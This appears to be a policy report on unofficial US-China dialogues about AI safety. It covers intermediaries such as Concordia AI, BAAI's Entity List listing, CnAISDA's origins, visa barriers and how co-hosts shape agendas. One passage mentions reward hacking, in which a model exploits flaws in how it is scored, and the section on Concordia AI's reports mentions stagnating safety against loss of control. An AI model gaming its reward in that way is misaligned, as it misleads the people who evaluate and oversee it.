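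The speakers largely agreed that existing safety methods were inadequate. Dawn Song of Berkeley explained how easily attackers can get around them, and Qiao Yu of the Shanghai AI Laboratory said researchers still understood little about the risks of large models. Chris Meserole had helped start the Brookings dialogue and now led the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. He wanted a shared vocabulary so that terms like "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) would mean the same thing everywhere.

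They differed more on how much to spend. Zhang proposed devoting 10% of AI research and development to safety and security. Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University supported one third, the minimum in the first two IDAIS statements, which Zhang had signed. Perhaps Zhang thought 10% was more realistic for a Chinese audience. Organizers can't assume that someone who signs a consensus statement will ask for the same thing at home.

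The session on governance came less than two months after the official talks in Geneva. Xue and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Carnegie's president, acknowledged that the two governments may have expected different things from those talks. Ryan Hass of Brookings later gave the same explanation for why the talks went poorly. Cuéllar's colleague Matt Sheehan suggested that experts in both countries first compare good practice and let each government improve safety separately, an approach he called "safety in parallel". A formal agreement could come later.

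The World AI Conference gave the forum much of its standing. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, and Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government, opened the forum. Concordia AI published a summary naming the speakers and posted recordings of the speeches on YouTube. The forum issued no joint statement, so participants didn't have to settle any disagreements. It was also a poor place to criticize one's own government, because a city official opened it and the speeches were recorded.

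The 2026 forum had a new subject in its title, agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, names five leading speakers. Bengio, Xue and Zhou Bowen had also spoken in 2024. The other two were Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy. The speakers discussed open-weight models, which anyone can download, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. The conference itself had become more prominent. Xi Jinping gave the keynote, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments.

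### How a bilingual intermediary helps

Concordia AI also helps clarify concepts. The usual Chinese term for AI safety, 人工智能安全, also means AI security. In English, "safety" means preventing accidents and misuse, while "security" means protecting a system from attack. When the intended meaning is unclear in a Chinese text, Concordia AI translates the term as "safety/security".

A foreign non-profit that invites ten Chinese experts on AI safety, using only the Chinese term in its letter, may get specialists in data protection or in keeping forbidden content out of chatbots. China's first national standard on generative AI security, issued in February 2024, for example, mentions deception and self-replication but sets no concrete measures against them. Its detailed tests are about content, and include checking at least 4,000 samples of training data, 96% of which must comply. An intermediary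 who knows both fields would ask the non-profit which risks it has in mind before sending the letter.

Concordia AI can also suggest whom to invite. For its 2024 report, it collected Chinese papers on the safety of frontier models and checked the last two or three names on each, since these authors usually direct the research. It listed a group if one of them had at least three relevant papers. Eleven groups qualified, mostly at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. The American program director who complained that Chinese partners chose guests by seniority would probably have found such a list useful.

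The method leaves out research on smaller models, and a publication record doesn't show whether officials listen to someone. Concordia AI also excluded lethal autonomous weapons from the report, so the list is of little use for a dialogue on military AI. The exclusion is reasonable for a report on civilian risks, and it also avoids a subject that is delicate for an organization based in Beijing.

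Concordia AI passes information in both directions between China and other countries. In Seoul, Tse told ministers that at least one major Chinese think tank with government ties and two state-funded laboratories were testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks. Foreign officials who doubted that China did such work could look up the examples. Concordia AI had also briefed more than a dozen organizations on its first report, including Brookings and Google DeepMind.

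At the Hong Kong session in December 2023, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic explained the company's safety levels, which require stronger protection as models become more capable. Concordia AI (2023) reports that it released a draft Chinese-language guide to good practice for frontier developers at the same session. It had written the guide with two Tsinghua institutes and a centre at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. There is no evidence of how many Chinese developers adopted the practices in the guide.

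Sellitto and CISS's Chen Qi both spoke in Hong Kong and, six months later, took part in the CISS-Brookings round in Bali. They were on different panels, and Concordia AI may have had nothing to do with the Bali invitations. But only a small circle of people attends these meetings, and an organization that runs an annual forum gets to know most of them.

### Larger institutions provide the stage

Concordia AI's documented events in mainland China all took place at or alongside a larger conference. This saves money and attracts speakers who are in town anyway. But BAAI or the organizers of the World AI Conference could end an arrangement by not offering a slot the next year. There is no public sign that either has used this power to change a programme, though Concordia AI would have good reason not to publicize such a change.

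The forum also has competition. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance at the 2025 conference. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance held a forum of its own a year later with more than 300 participants, according to its *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). A foreign organization that mainly wants a public platform in Shanghai could work with Tsinghua instead, which also has the standing to host a closed meeting.

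The Singapore office gives Concordia AI another place to hold meetings, but the organization relies on official goodwill there too. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority supported both the workshop with SAIF and an open event that Concordia AI announced as *Frontier AI Safety in 2026* (2026).

### Keeping the trust of both sides

Concordia AI is valuable as an intermediary only while both sides confide in it. It needs Chinese laboratories to share their plans and accept its invitations, but it also needs foreign readers to believe that it would report bad news about those laboratories. Its dependence on the laboratories gives it an incentive to be tactful, and its consulting income adds to the worry that it might soften bad news.

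Concordia AI's published work suggests that it reports bad news. In the 2024 report, it found that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek had disclosed some safety measures but no tests for the more extreme risks. It also pointed out that the laboratory claimed to have reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored, without showing how it measured success. The laboratory had co-written the draft guide only five months earlier. The criticism evidently did not end the relationship, as four of the laboratory's staff spoke at Concordia AI's forum two months after the report.

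In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that protection against misuse was improving in the models it monitors but safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. An organization that only wanted to please Chinese developers would not have published these findings. Outsiders cannot see what it leaves out, such as a remark from a private meeting or a finding a client asked it not to release.

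### Relying on one source

A foreign organizer that depends on Concordia AI for both introductions and information could mistake the views of a small group for wider opinion in China. For example, a foundation might ask it to suggest Chinese guests for a meeting on loss of control. Concordia AI would sensibly suggest people who have published or spoken on the subject, and they might turn out to be worried. If the foundation then read the newsletter, which follows many of the same people, it could take this as separate evidence and conclude that concern is widespread in China, even though nobody had lied to it.

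Concordia AI has itself warned that the most worried scientists don't speak for everyone, describing the experts who agreed on red lines in the IDAIS dialogues as a "small but influential" group. Its newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* also covered a safety report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority for governance.

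Still, English-language readers can easily end up relying on Concordia AI. The usual count of AI dialogues comes from Concordia AI, and when the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone covered safety at the 2026 World AI Conference, it quoted Concordia AI's Tse.

*CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), from the scholar Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, includes a translation from CAICT's November 2025 safety report. This is probably the report Concordia AI summarized. If so, readers can compare the summary with the translation. The Asia Society published its own account of the 2026 conference, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), which also covers safety priorities.

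Foreign groups can also find introductions outside Concordia AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, took a method for spotting early signs of loss of control to a forum at Fudan University and another in Beijing. Its staff and their companions also held private discussions, according to the institute's *Ahead of Beijing*. An organizer that also meets people this way can ask them who is missing from Concordia AI's list.

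## How close are these hosts to the Chinese government, and what follows from it?

All the Chinese hosts have ties to the state, but to different parts of it. CISS has links to the foreign ministry through its people and research, BAAI receives public money, and Concordia AI has the fewest visible ties. A well-connected host gives a dialogue a better chance of reaching decision-makers, but also makes it harder to tell whose view a participant is expressing. With BAAI, American export controls also limit what a foreign partner may share.

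### What outsiders can observe

A fully independent host would be hard to find. *Chinese Think Tanks in the Xi Jinping Era* (Jargad, 2025) reports that every think tank in China has a supervising body that influences its agenda. The study was written for an Indian think tank and draws partly on 14 interviews with researchers and former officials in China and India. University and semi-official think tanks take their administrative rank from the body above them. A 2015 party and government directive made public diplomacy one of their official functions, alongside policy advice. The party's Propaganda Department, rather than its policy research office, took charge of the national pilot programme for leading think tanks.

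Jargad cites a Chinese scholar, Zhu, who thinks Western tests of independence mean little in a system where links to the government are normal. A foreign partner may learn more by asking which part of the government a host is linked to, and how.

The table compares six hosts and shows their roles in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network Chinese experts launched in February 2025 to represent China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes.

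| Host | Known funding | Leaders | Work for or with government |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISS | Belongs to Tsinghua, a state university; budget not public | Early chair Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister | Research for three ministries; Tsinghua is the centre of CnAISDA |
| BAAI | Central government and Beijing city | Scientists | Tests AI models; CnAISDA member |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Support from Shanghai's government; amount not public | Dean Andrew Yao, whose scientific work Xi Jinping has publicly praised | Co-hosted CnAISDA's launch |
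| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Support from Shanghai's government; amount not public | Director Zhou Bowen chairs a group on AI safety standards | Tests AI models; CnAISDA member |
| Concordia AI | Consulting fees; said in 2024 that no government funds it | Founder Brian Tse is a former banker | Tse advises the World AI Conference and sits on an industry alliance's safety committee |
| China Arms Control and Disarmament Association | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

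BAAI disputes that it is a state body. In March 2025 it called itself a private non-profit research institution, according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025). In October 2023, Guest and colleagues had described it as a "quasi-government organization" with funding from the central government and the city of Beijing, and suspected that the United States had no equivalent. Both descriptions could be true if "private" refers only to BAAI's legal form. But BAAI used the word while protesting against American trade restrictions, so it had a reason to play down its links to the state.

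The table has little on who appoints these leaders, which may matter more than who pays. The presidents of Chinese universities are generally party officials, according to the Carnegie Endowment study *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). That gives the party at least an indirect say over Tsinghua's centres. It is unclear who chooses the directors of BAAI and the two Shanghai institutes.

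Individuals can also have better access to the government than their institutions do. Xue Lan of Tsinghua advises the State Council and chaired an advisory body to the science ministry. In 2021 that body published ethical norms for AI, including that it stay under human control. Zeng Yi sits on a national committee on AI governance, and his Beijing institute works rather like an AI safety institute for the city. A foreign group that wants the science ministry to hear its proposal might do better with Xue than with a retired diplomat, even though both would host the group on the same campus.

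### The arms control association

The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) works with INHR, a Geneva-based group, on a US-China dialogue about AI. One session covered how AI could increase or reduce biological risks. Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on their donations, made or arranged a €115,000 grant for it. Its *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* gives the amount but does not identify who funds or supervises CACDA. If the association follows the usual rule, it has a supervising body. The foreign ministry is an obvious candidate because it handles arms control, but this is only a guess.

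The American side also had close government ties. A former US official who took part told the news site DefenseScoop that good Track II dialogues have some connection to official ones. Former officials, including this participant and the retired general Jack Shanahan, could talk to their old colleagues over a beer, and the participant hoped their Chinese counterparts did the same.

Founders Pledge also quotes a participant who assumed that somebody at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans. The participant did not mind, saying, "We actually want to impart information." A report through Chinese intelligence might even arrive faster. This attitude makes sense if the aim is to convince Beijing that American research on pathogens is defensive, but less so if the discussion turns to how someone might use AI to design a pathogen.

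### The Soviet precedent

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, argued that foreign experts sometimes had considerable influence on the Soviet Union, an authoritarian state where they could not lobby legislators or campaign in the press. He studied contacts between Soviet and Western scientists, including the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons. Founders Pledge uses his argument to explain why it funds dialogues with China.

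The argument starts from how few people decided Soviet security policy. Scientists with access to the Politburo or the general secretary could bring them an idea from abroad without first winning over the ministries. If the general secretary liked it, the scientists could prevail over the objections of the armed forces and the arms industry. In a more open system, they would have had to persuade many more people, any of whom might have stopped them.

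The Soviet authorities kept even basic figures on the military balance so secret that moderates in Moscow had to get them from Western colleagues. The moderates later used what they learned in policy debates under Mikhail Gorbachev. At times the American and Soviet scientists complemented each other, because the Americans knew more about the risks and the Soviets were closer to the people in power.

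Founders Pledge points out that China's party-state was modelled on the Soviet one, also has a Politburo and a general secretary, and has become more centralized under Xi. It therefore thinks similar influence might be possible in Beijing, but calls this "a major uncertainty". Founders Pledge also has an interest in the answer. Besides the CACDA session, it made or arranged a $100,000 grant for the Brookings dialogue with CISS, and it recommended funding FAR.AI, which housed IDAIS at the time. Much of the case for those grants depends on well-connected scientists being able to influence Beijing.

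The argument's weak point is that it depends on one person. A general secretary who can push a good idea through against opposition can also ignore it, and then the scientists have nobody else to turn to. The moderates in Evangelista's example needed a leader like Gorbachev, and there had been well-connected Soviet scientists for decades before he took office.

They had some earlier successes. In the early 1960s, the Soviet side rejected American proposals to send inspectors to check for secret nuclear tests. Scientists at Pugwash suggested sealed automatic detectors that could tell a test from an earthquake, and two senior American officials credited the scientists with a breakthrough. The governments did not use the detectors, but according to Founders Pledge the idea helped revive the talks that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

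The record on biological weapons is much worse. Founders Pledge lists the treaty banning them among those that Pugwash may have influenced, but the Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ken Alibek, a defector from that programme, recalled that Soviet officials were sure the Americans were secretly doing the same. Founders Pledge concludes that more contact between experts might have removed this suspicion, and that may be right. But the case also shows that scientists can help get a treaty signed without controlling, or even knowing, what their state does in secret, and the same could be true of scientists in a dialogue on AI and biology.

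In the best recent Chinese example, unofficial dialogues carried a warning rather than a policy proposal. In 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials raised this fear through unofficial dialogues with American institutions. It reached the Pentagon, whose leaders telephoned their Chinese counterparts to reassure them. This account of the dialogues' role comes from one unnamed person. If it is right, the channel was useful because of its link to the state, since a message from scholars without such links would probably not have alarmed the Pentagon.

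### How Chinese experts built CnAISDA

CnAISDA offers a way to test Evangelista's argument in China, because many of the people who host or attend the AI dialogues also built it. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and news reports. Carnegie runs dialogues with Chinese partners, and Oliver Guest had earlier written advice for organizers, so neither is a complete outsider, but they are frank about the network's weaknesses.

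The idea of a government institute for AI safety came from abroad. In November 2023, Chinese scientists and officials attended the British AI summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced the first such institutes. Seven months later, several Chinese panellists at BAAI's annual conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese counterpart. In July 2024 the party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks it meant.

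Groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up competing institutes, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. After months of rumours, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the event. The network includes Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry, so the government did not have to choose between the rivals.

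This history supports part of Evangelista's argument. A small group of experts with good connections at home and abroad took up a foreign idea, and within 15 months China had its own version. Fu Ying wrote that the network had government support. Singer and colleagues find her claim credible, although they could not establish which ministry gave it support or exactly how the network is related to the government.

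But the experts did not have to overcome powerful opposition, because the network required very little of anyone. When Carnegie published its study in June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff or budget of its own. The British institute had started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA did not test models itself or impose requirements on Chinese companies. Its website was only in English, and its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in Chinese.

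Singer and colleagues suspect that Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a seat in international discussions. They also see signs of wider influence. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for systems to monitor risks, give warnings and respond to emergencies. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments that resemble those international developers made in Seoul. Singer and colleagues could not trace any substantive change in domestic safety policy to CnAISDA, but their study came out only four months after the network's launch.

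On this evidence, connections helped the experts get a foreign idea accepted, and the government accepted the version that required the least of it. A foreign organizer who proposes sharing information between institutes might therefore reasonably hope that a host like Tsinghua could get the proposal adopted. A proposal that would slow down Chinese developers would be much harder to get adopted, and CnAISDA's history does not show whether a host could manage it.

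### Official policy or a tolerated opinion?

At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Andrew Yao warned that people were creating a new species far more powerful than themselves and would be eliminated if they did nothing. A foreigner who heard this and knew of Xi's letter praising Yao's work might conclude that Xi shared Yao's fear.

The speech shows only that a famous scientist can express such a view at a conference the government supports. Singer and colleagues consider Yao's concern sincere, but describe the experts around CnAISDA as a minority in a policy debate that is mostly about development and competitiveness. The authorities may tolerate a view because they agree with it, because it makes China look responsible abroad, or because they see no harm in it, and the speaker may not know which reason applies.

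The reverse problem is that participants only repeat official positions. Organizers and participants told Founders Pledge that Chinese guests often read prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more freely outside them. Jargad heard similar things about Chinese visitors to India, but thinks even set narratives are useful because they show the party-state's priorities. For example, if a CISS expert reads the usual position on military AI but adds a sentence about biological weapons that was missing a year earlier, that sentence may deserve more attention than the rest of the speech.

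Mistaking a delegate's assurance for a government commitment could be dangerous. Reuters reported that Chinese delegates at an unofficial nuclear dialogue had assured the Americans that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. The delegates may have been passing on an official message or giving their own reading of Chinese doctrine, but they could not bind Beijing in either case. An American planner who relied on the assurance might take risks in a crisis that would otherwise seem too great. Founders Pledge, which helped fund the dialogue, warns that such claims need careful checking.

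A foreign partner can reduce this confusion by asking Chinese participants whether they are describing a policy, a debate among officials or their own opinion. Participants won't always be able to answer. The partner can also compare what people with different connections say. Agreement between a CISS scholar and an engineer from the Shanghai AI Laboratory is better evidence than agreement between two CISS scholars, though the scholar and the engineer may also have read the same official guidance.

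### Both sides report to their governments

People who run these dialogues respond to worries about state ties by saying that everyone has them. Organizers told Founders Pledge that both sides expect each other to brief officials at home, even if no official attends. Founders Pledge regards these briefings as the purpose of the dialogues, and does not recommend funding dialogues that have no connection to policymakers. Guest and colleagues add that unequal ties have a precedent, since the Soviet scientists at Pugwash were also closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs.

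The reply is a good answer to the claim that reporting home is itself improper, but it is less convincing on what participants can say publicly. Ryan Hass can brief American officials and still call the talks those officials held in Geneva "shambolic" on a podcast. Founders Pledge believes that Chinese participants attend only with the party's permission, and they could lose their next invitation or face worse consequences for similar public criticism.

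Founders Pledge writes that in many Track II dialogues both sides have instructions from their governments. Where that is true, the participants are not speaking only for themselves, and the usual definition of Track II no longer fits. An agreement between them may show that their governments are ready to negotiate, whereas one between independent experts shows that the proposal makes sense to people who know the subject. Evidence that governments are ready to negotiate is more valuable, but the other participants need to know that this is what the agreement may mean.

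Some participants may attend mainly to gather information. One person told Founders Pledge that some dialogues were "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other bodies. Foreign participants should assume that anything they say could reach the Chinese government, whichever institution is hosting. That is harmless or even helpful for a proposal to set up a hotline, but it is a concern for unpublished technical work, because safety research can also make AI systems more capable. Training a model on human feedback, for example, makes it both better behaved and more useful. Guest and colleagues advise organizers to avoid technical specifics for this reason, and in BAAI's case American law is a further reason.

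### BAAI on the American trade blacklist

The US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List on 25 March 2025. The list names foreign organizations that American officials consider a threat to national security or foreign policy. BAAI was one of 80 additions that day, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025).

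The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) gives a single explanation for listing both BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology. It accuses them of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items to support China's military modernization, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". It does not specify which organization did what, name a model or describe a purchase. The committee that decides on additions must base them on specific facts, but does not have to publish those facts.

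BAAI rejected the accusation, calling the decision wrong and "without any factual basis", MLex reported. It demanded that Washington reverse the decision, according to Chen's *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported the response more fully. BAAI argued that its research was publicly accessible and that it had taken part in international dialogues on AI safety. It said it had released about 200 models, which users had downloaded more than 600 million times.

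Neither side has proved its case in public. BAAI could release models openly and still do separate work for the military, and the military could use an open model without BAAI's help. BAAI cited its safety dialogues to defend itself, and foreign partners should expect hosts to use their meetings this way, whether or not the hosts deserve the support.

The listing restricts the supply of items but does not restrict contact with people. Anyone who wants to export, re-export or transfer an item covered by the American export rules needs a licence if BAAI is a party to the transaction, and officials refuse these licences by default. The requirement also covers some products made outside the United States, so it can apply to a Singaporean or British partner. "Items" include hardware, software and technology, although the export rules generally exempt information that is already public.

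If an American non-profit wanted to hold another dialogue with BAAI, the listing would not stop it from meeting BAAI's scientists, signing a joint statement with them or paying for a room. Its speakers could generally present published papers, but they would probably need a licence to give BAAI a server with advanced American chips or a copy of unpublished software for testing models. A discussion of red lines would not raise this problem, but the non-profit would need legal advice well before a session in which both sides test a new model.

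Many organizations will keep a greater distance than the law requires. Singer and colleagues thought BAAI's listing could also make it harder for others in CnAISDA to work with Americans. Nobody from BAAI signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai four months after the listing, but that meeting was in a different city and had new hosts, which could also explain BAAI's absence from the signatories. A funder may have a separate objection to paying BAAI. Founders Pledge mentions the risk of subsidizing sensitive technology as a reason not to fund Chinese organizations directly.

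### The other hosts and American visas

None of the other hosts in the table appears in the legal text that added BAAI to the Entity List. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) found that the Commerce Department made no additions between October 2025 and late June 2026 because a truce in the trade war led it to pause measures against China. By November it was adding names again. *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports the addition of seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, none of which hosts dialogues.

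These announcements do not cover every addition, so a foreign partner should search the current list before signing an agreement. It should also check whether BAAI is still listed, although removing an organization takes a unanimous committee vote and adding one takes only a majority. It should search for each organization under more than one name, since BAAI's entry, for example, has four aliases, including Zhiyuan, the institute's Chinese name.

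Restrictions on listed organizations could extend to companies they own in 2027. In September 2025 the department applied its restrictions to any company in which listed organizations hold at least half the shares, then suspended the rule two months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. If the suspension ends then, any company at least half owned by BAAI would face the same restrictions as BAAI, even if the company itself is not on the list.

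The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies that it believes support the Chinese military. Listed companies cannot get Pentagon contracts, but the list imposes no formal sanctions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military*. An American think tank could still meet people from a listed company, though a think tank that also does research for the Pentagon might prefer not to.

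Visas are a separate matter because the Entity List restricts trade, not travel. In May 2020, President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas if they had ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. The proclamation did not directly cover someone coming to a two-day meeting on a business visa, but consular officers can refuse or delay a visitor's visa over concerns about sensitive technology. A scientist from BAAI would be an obvious candidate for extra checks, and a delay of a few weeks could mean missing the meeting.

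Organizers can avoid US visa problems by meeting in another country. None of the five IDAIS meetings took place in the United States, nor did any CISS-Brookings round since 2024 whose location is public. The organizers have not said whether visas were a reason, and Munich and Singapore have other advantages as venues. If an American group insists on meeting in Washington, the US government, rather than China's, may keep some of the Chinese guests away.

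## What does shared control of the agenda and guest list cost?

A foreign organizer that shares control with a Chinese partner may have to give up some topics and guests, and those who attend may speak less freely. The partner also gains some credibility from the organizer's reputation. American analysts have described all four drawbacks in dialogues on other subjects. There is much less public evidence about AI dialogues, and it includes no clear case of a Chinese co-host removing a topic.

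### What American analysts told Hoover

The most detailed complaints come from the Hoover Institution's *Think Tanks*, a chapter of a report on Chinese influence in the United States. Hoover and the Asia Society issued the report in November 2018, according to *Chinese Influence, American Interests* (Kuo 2019), an interview with one of the report's editors. The chapter draws on 2018 interviews with 17 analysts at 11 think tanks in Washington and New York, including Brookings, Carnegie and the Asia Society itself. All but one were China specialists, and about half had worked for the US government.

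They said dialogues had become less open and less productive under Xi Jinping. Several long-running ones had shrunk or ended. A Chinese think tank or university that wanted to host foreigners needed approval from the central government, which vetted the topics and the foreign participants. One analyst had given up many joint events because they had to be "framed in a way to fit the Chinese narrative". Another used to alternate a programme for young American and Chinese strategists between the two countries, but had moved it out of China because of the political atmosphere.

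Chinese officials also tried to influence who attended events in the United States. Before Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke at a Washington think tank, the Chinese embassy asked for the guest list and demanded that the organizers disinvite several people, including a senior China scholar. The organizers refused. Another think tank would not drop a Taiwanese speaker from a separate event, and Beijing withdrew its offer of a visit by Wang. According to the analysts, think tanks rejected most but not all such requests.

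A foreign co-convener in China would probably find it harder to refuse. The think tanks in these cases controlled the venue and the invitations, so they risked losing a speaker at most. For a meeting in Beijing, the Chinese partner submits the guest list to the authorities under its own name. The foreign side could lose the whole meeting if it insists on a guest the partner won't submit.

The interviews have other limits. The analysts are anonymous and represent one side, and the chapter includes no reply from the Chinese organizers they criticized. The chapter collects individual incidents without estimating how many dialogues went smoothly. It also predates both IDAIS and the CISS-Brookings dialogue.

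In *Dissenting Opinion*, the China scholar Susan Shirk accepted the report's factual research but thought it exaggerated the threat by mixing legitimate activities with coercive and covert ones. Her distinction is useful here because a Chinese partner that asks for a different speaker is not subverting American democracy, though the request may still be a good reason to look for another partner.

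More recent evidence suggests that the vetting continued. *U.S.-China Scholarly Recoupling* (Kennedy, 2024) collects essays from two conferences that the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and Peking University held in 2023. In one essay, the American historian Stephen Platt wrote that getting clearance for the Beijing conference had clearly taken months of work behind the scenes, although its subject was only academic exchange. Kennedy writes in the conclusion that security restrictions by both governments have, among other effects, made it difficult to hold conferences on certain topics.

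### How topics drop out

A Chinese partner or an official reviewing the application can refuse a topic. The foreign side may also leave a topic out because it expects a refusal or wants to be invited back, and these omissions leave no trace. One analyst told Hoover that their institute generally did not take on projects about Taiwan or Xinjiang. An American think tank with a centre in Greater China sometimes kept sensitive subjects out of the centre's public events to protect its position there.

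Jian (2023), in *The Constructive Role of Scholarship in the China-US Relationship*, explained that Chinese scholars are reluctant to discuss domestic issues that Americans want to raise, because Chinese nationalists may attack them and their remarks may cause misunderstandings about official policy. Jian, a scholar at Fudan University and a former diplomat, would set aside Taiwan and the South China Sea and start with subjects where agreement is more likely, such as travel restrictions, climate change or weapons proliferation.

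In Kennedy's volume, Lei Shaohua of Peking University proposes a similar order for AI. Scholars would first agree on general principles of AI governance, then discuss law and ethics, and leave technical and industrial standards for later. Wu Chunsi, an arms control scholar in Shanghai, gives the best argument for planning an agenda this carefully, which is that the two sides waste an opportunity if they meet only to repeat their positions or criticize each other.

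The dialogue may never get to the hard topics, because whoever wants to avoid them can always say it is too early. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) offers some evidence on this from a long-running series of Track 1.5 nuclear meetings that began in 2004. For most of that time, the meetings had two Chinese co-hosts: the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which Santoro and Gromoll describe as affiliated with the foreign ministry, and a think tank with ties to the People's Liberation Army.

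At first the Chinese participants disliked the word "deterrence", which they associated with blackmail. The two sides needed four or five years to reach a common understanding of basic concepts. They went on to discuss sensitive topics, including missile defence, crisis management and American nuclear policy. But the Chinese side would not move to official talks, which was one reason the Americans suspended the dialogue in 2019. Santoro helped organize the dialogue and a Pentagon agency paid for most of it, so the review is hardly independent, but it openly acknowledges the failure to reach official talks.

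### Illustration: ten topics and three vetoes a side

Suppose a foreign organizer and a Chinese partner list ten possible topics, and each strikes out three. Between four and seven topics remain, depending on how much their choices overlap. If each side chooses at random, each has a 70% chance of keeping a given topic, and the chance that both keep it is 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so on average 4.9 topics remain.

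| Topics that both sides strike out | Topics left | Chance if the vetoes are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 29.2% |
| 1 | 5 | 52.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 17.5% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.8% |

A foreign organizer working alone would still veto three topics and keep seven. The partner's vetoes therefore remove between zero and three of those seven, or 2.1 on average.

Real vetoes are not random, however. If a subject embarrasses both sides, the partner's veto changes nothing, because the foreign side would have dropped the topic anyway. A veto does more harm when only one side wants to avoid the subject. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reported that Washington accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property by "distilling" American models, or training their own models on the output, while Beijing attacked American limits on chip exports. If each side vetoed the other's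 complaint, the dialogue would lose only two topics out of ten, but they might be the two that the governments cared about most.

### Is a missing topic proof of a veto?

A topic can be missing from an AI dialogue for many reasons. The IDAIS statements leave out military uses of AI wherever the scientists meet, and Guest and colleagues advised organizers to leave them out too. Colin Kahl's essay on military AI left out American export controls, which can be explained without a Chinese veto.

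Better evidence would be a draft agenda that includes a topic missing from the final version, or an account by one of the planners. Neither appears to be public for any of the AI dialogues. Their absence offers little reassurance, because co-conveners who want to keep working together have little reason to publish their disagreements.

Some sensitive subjects have stayed on the agenda. CISS and Brookings have discussed military AI for years, and loss of control is central to the statement scientists signed in Shanghai. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, took a delegation to Beijing to discuss how to prevent accidental or unauthorized nuclear use. According to NTI, the Chinese expert Jiang Tianjiao spoke there about obstacles to a dialogue on nuclear weapons and AI. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and its Chinese partner put semiconductors on the agenda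 of their October 2025 meeting in Beijing.

Even Taiwan comes up in unofficial dialogues. NCAFP (2023), a report by the National Committee on American Foreign Policy in New York, describes a Chinese participant reminding the Americans that a call between Xi and Biden had not prevented Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei. An American group organized that dialogue, so the example shows that Chinese guests will argue about Taiwan with Americans, but not that a Chinese host would put it on the agenda.

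Even when foreign organizers get a topic onto the agenda, their Chinese counterparts may not be willing to discuss it fully. The Chinese authors in the CISS-Brookings dialogue, for example, wrote little about their own country's armed forces.

### Fu Ying's choice of partners

The Hoover interviewees singled out Fu Ying, who would soon chair CISS, and several said she worked hard to structure projects in China's favour. They said she mostly chose American partners she considered sympathetic to the Chinese government's perspective and kept out people with challenging views. In one case involving her, a US think tank was strongly advised to exclude a well-known China specialist if it wanted a meeting to go ahead.

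At a meeting on one of her projects, Fu also said she hoped some of those involved would take government jobs, since otherwise the project would not have been worth much. But most Track II organizers want this too, since they hope their ideas will reach officials.

There are other reasons not to apply the criticism directly to the AI dialogues. The chapter concedes that Fu did not work only with sympathetic scholars, and it does not name anyone she excluded. In the CISS-Brookings dialogue, the American side seems to have chosen its own team, which includes Kahl and Jacquelyn Schneider and is not a group of Beijing sympathizers.

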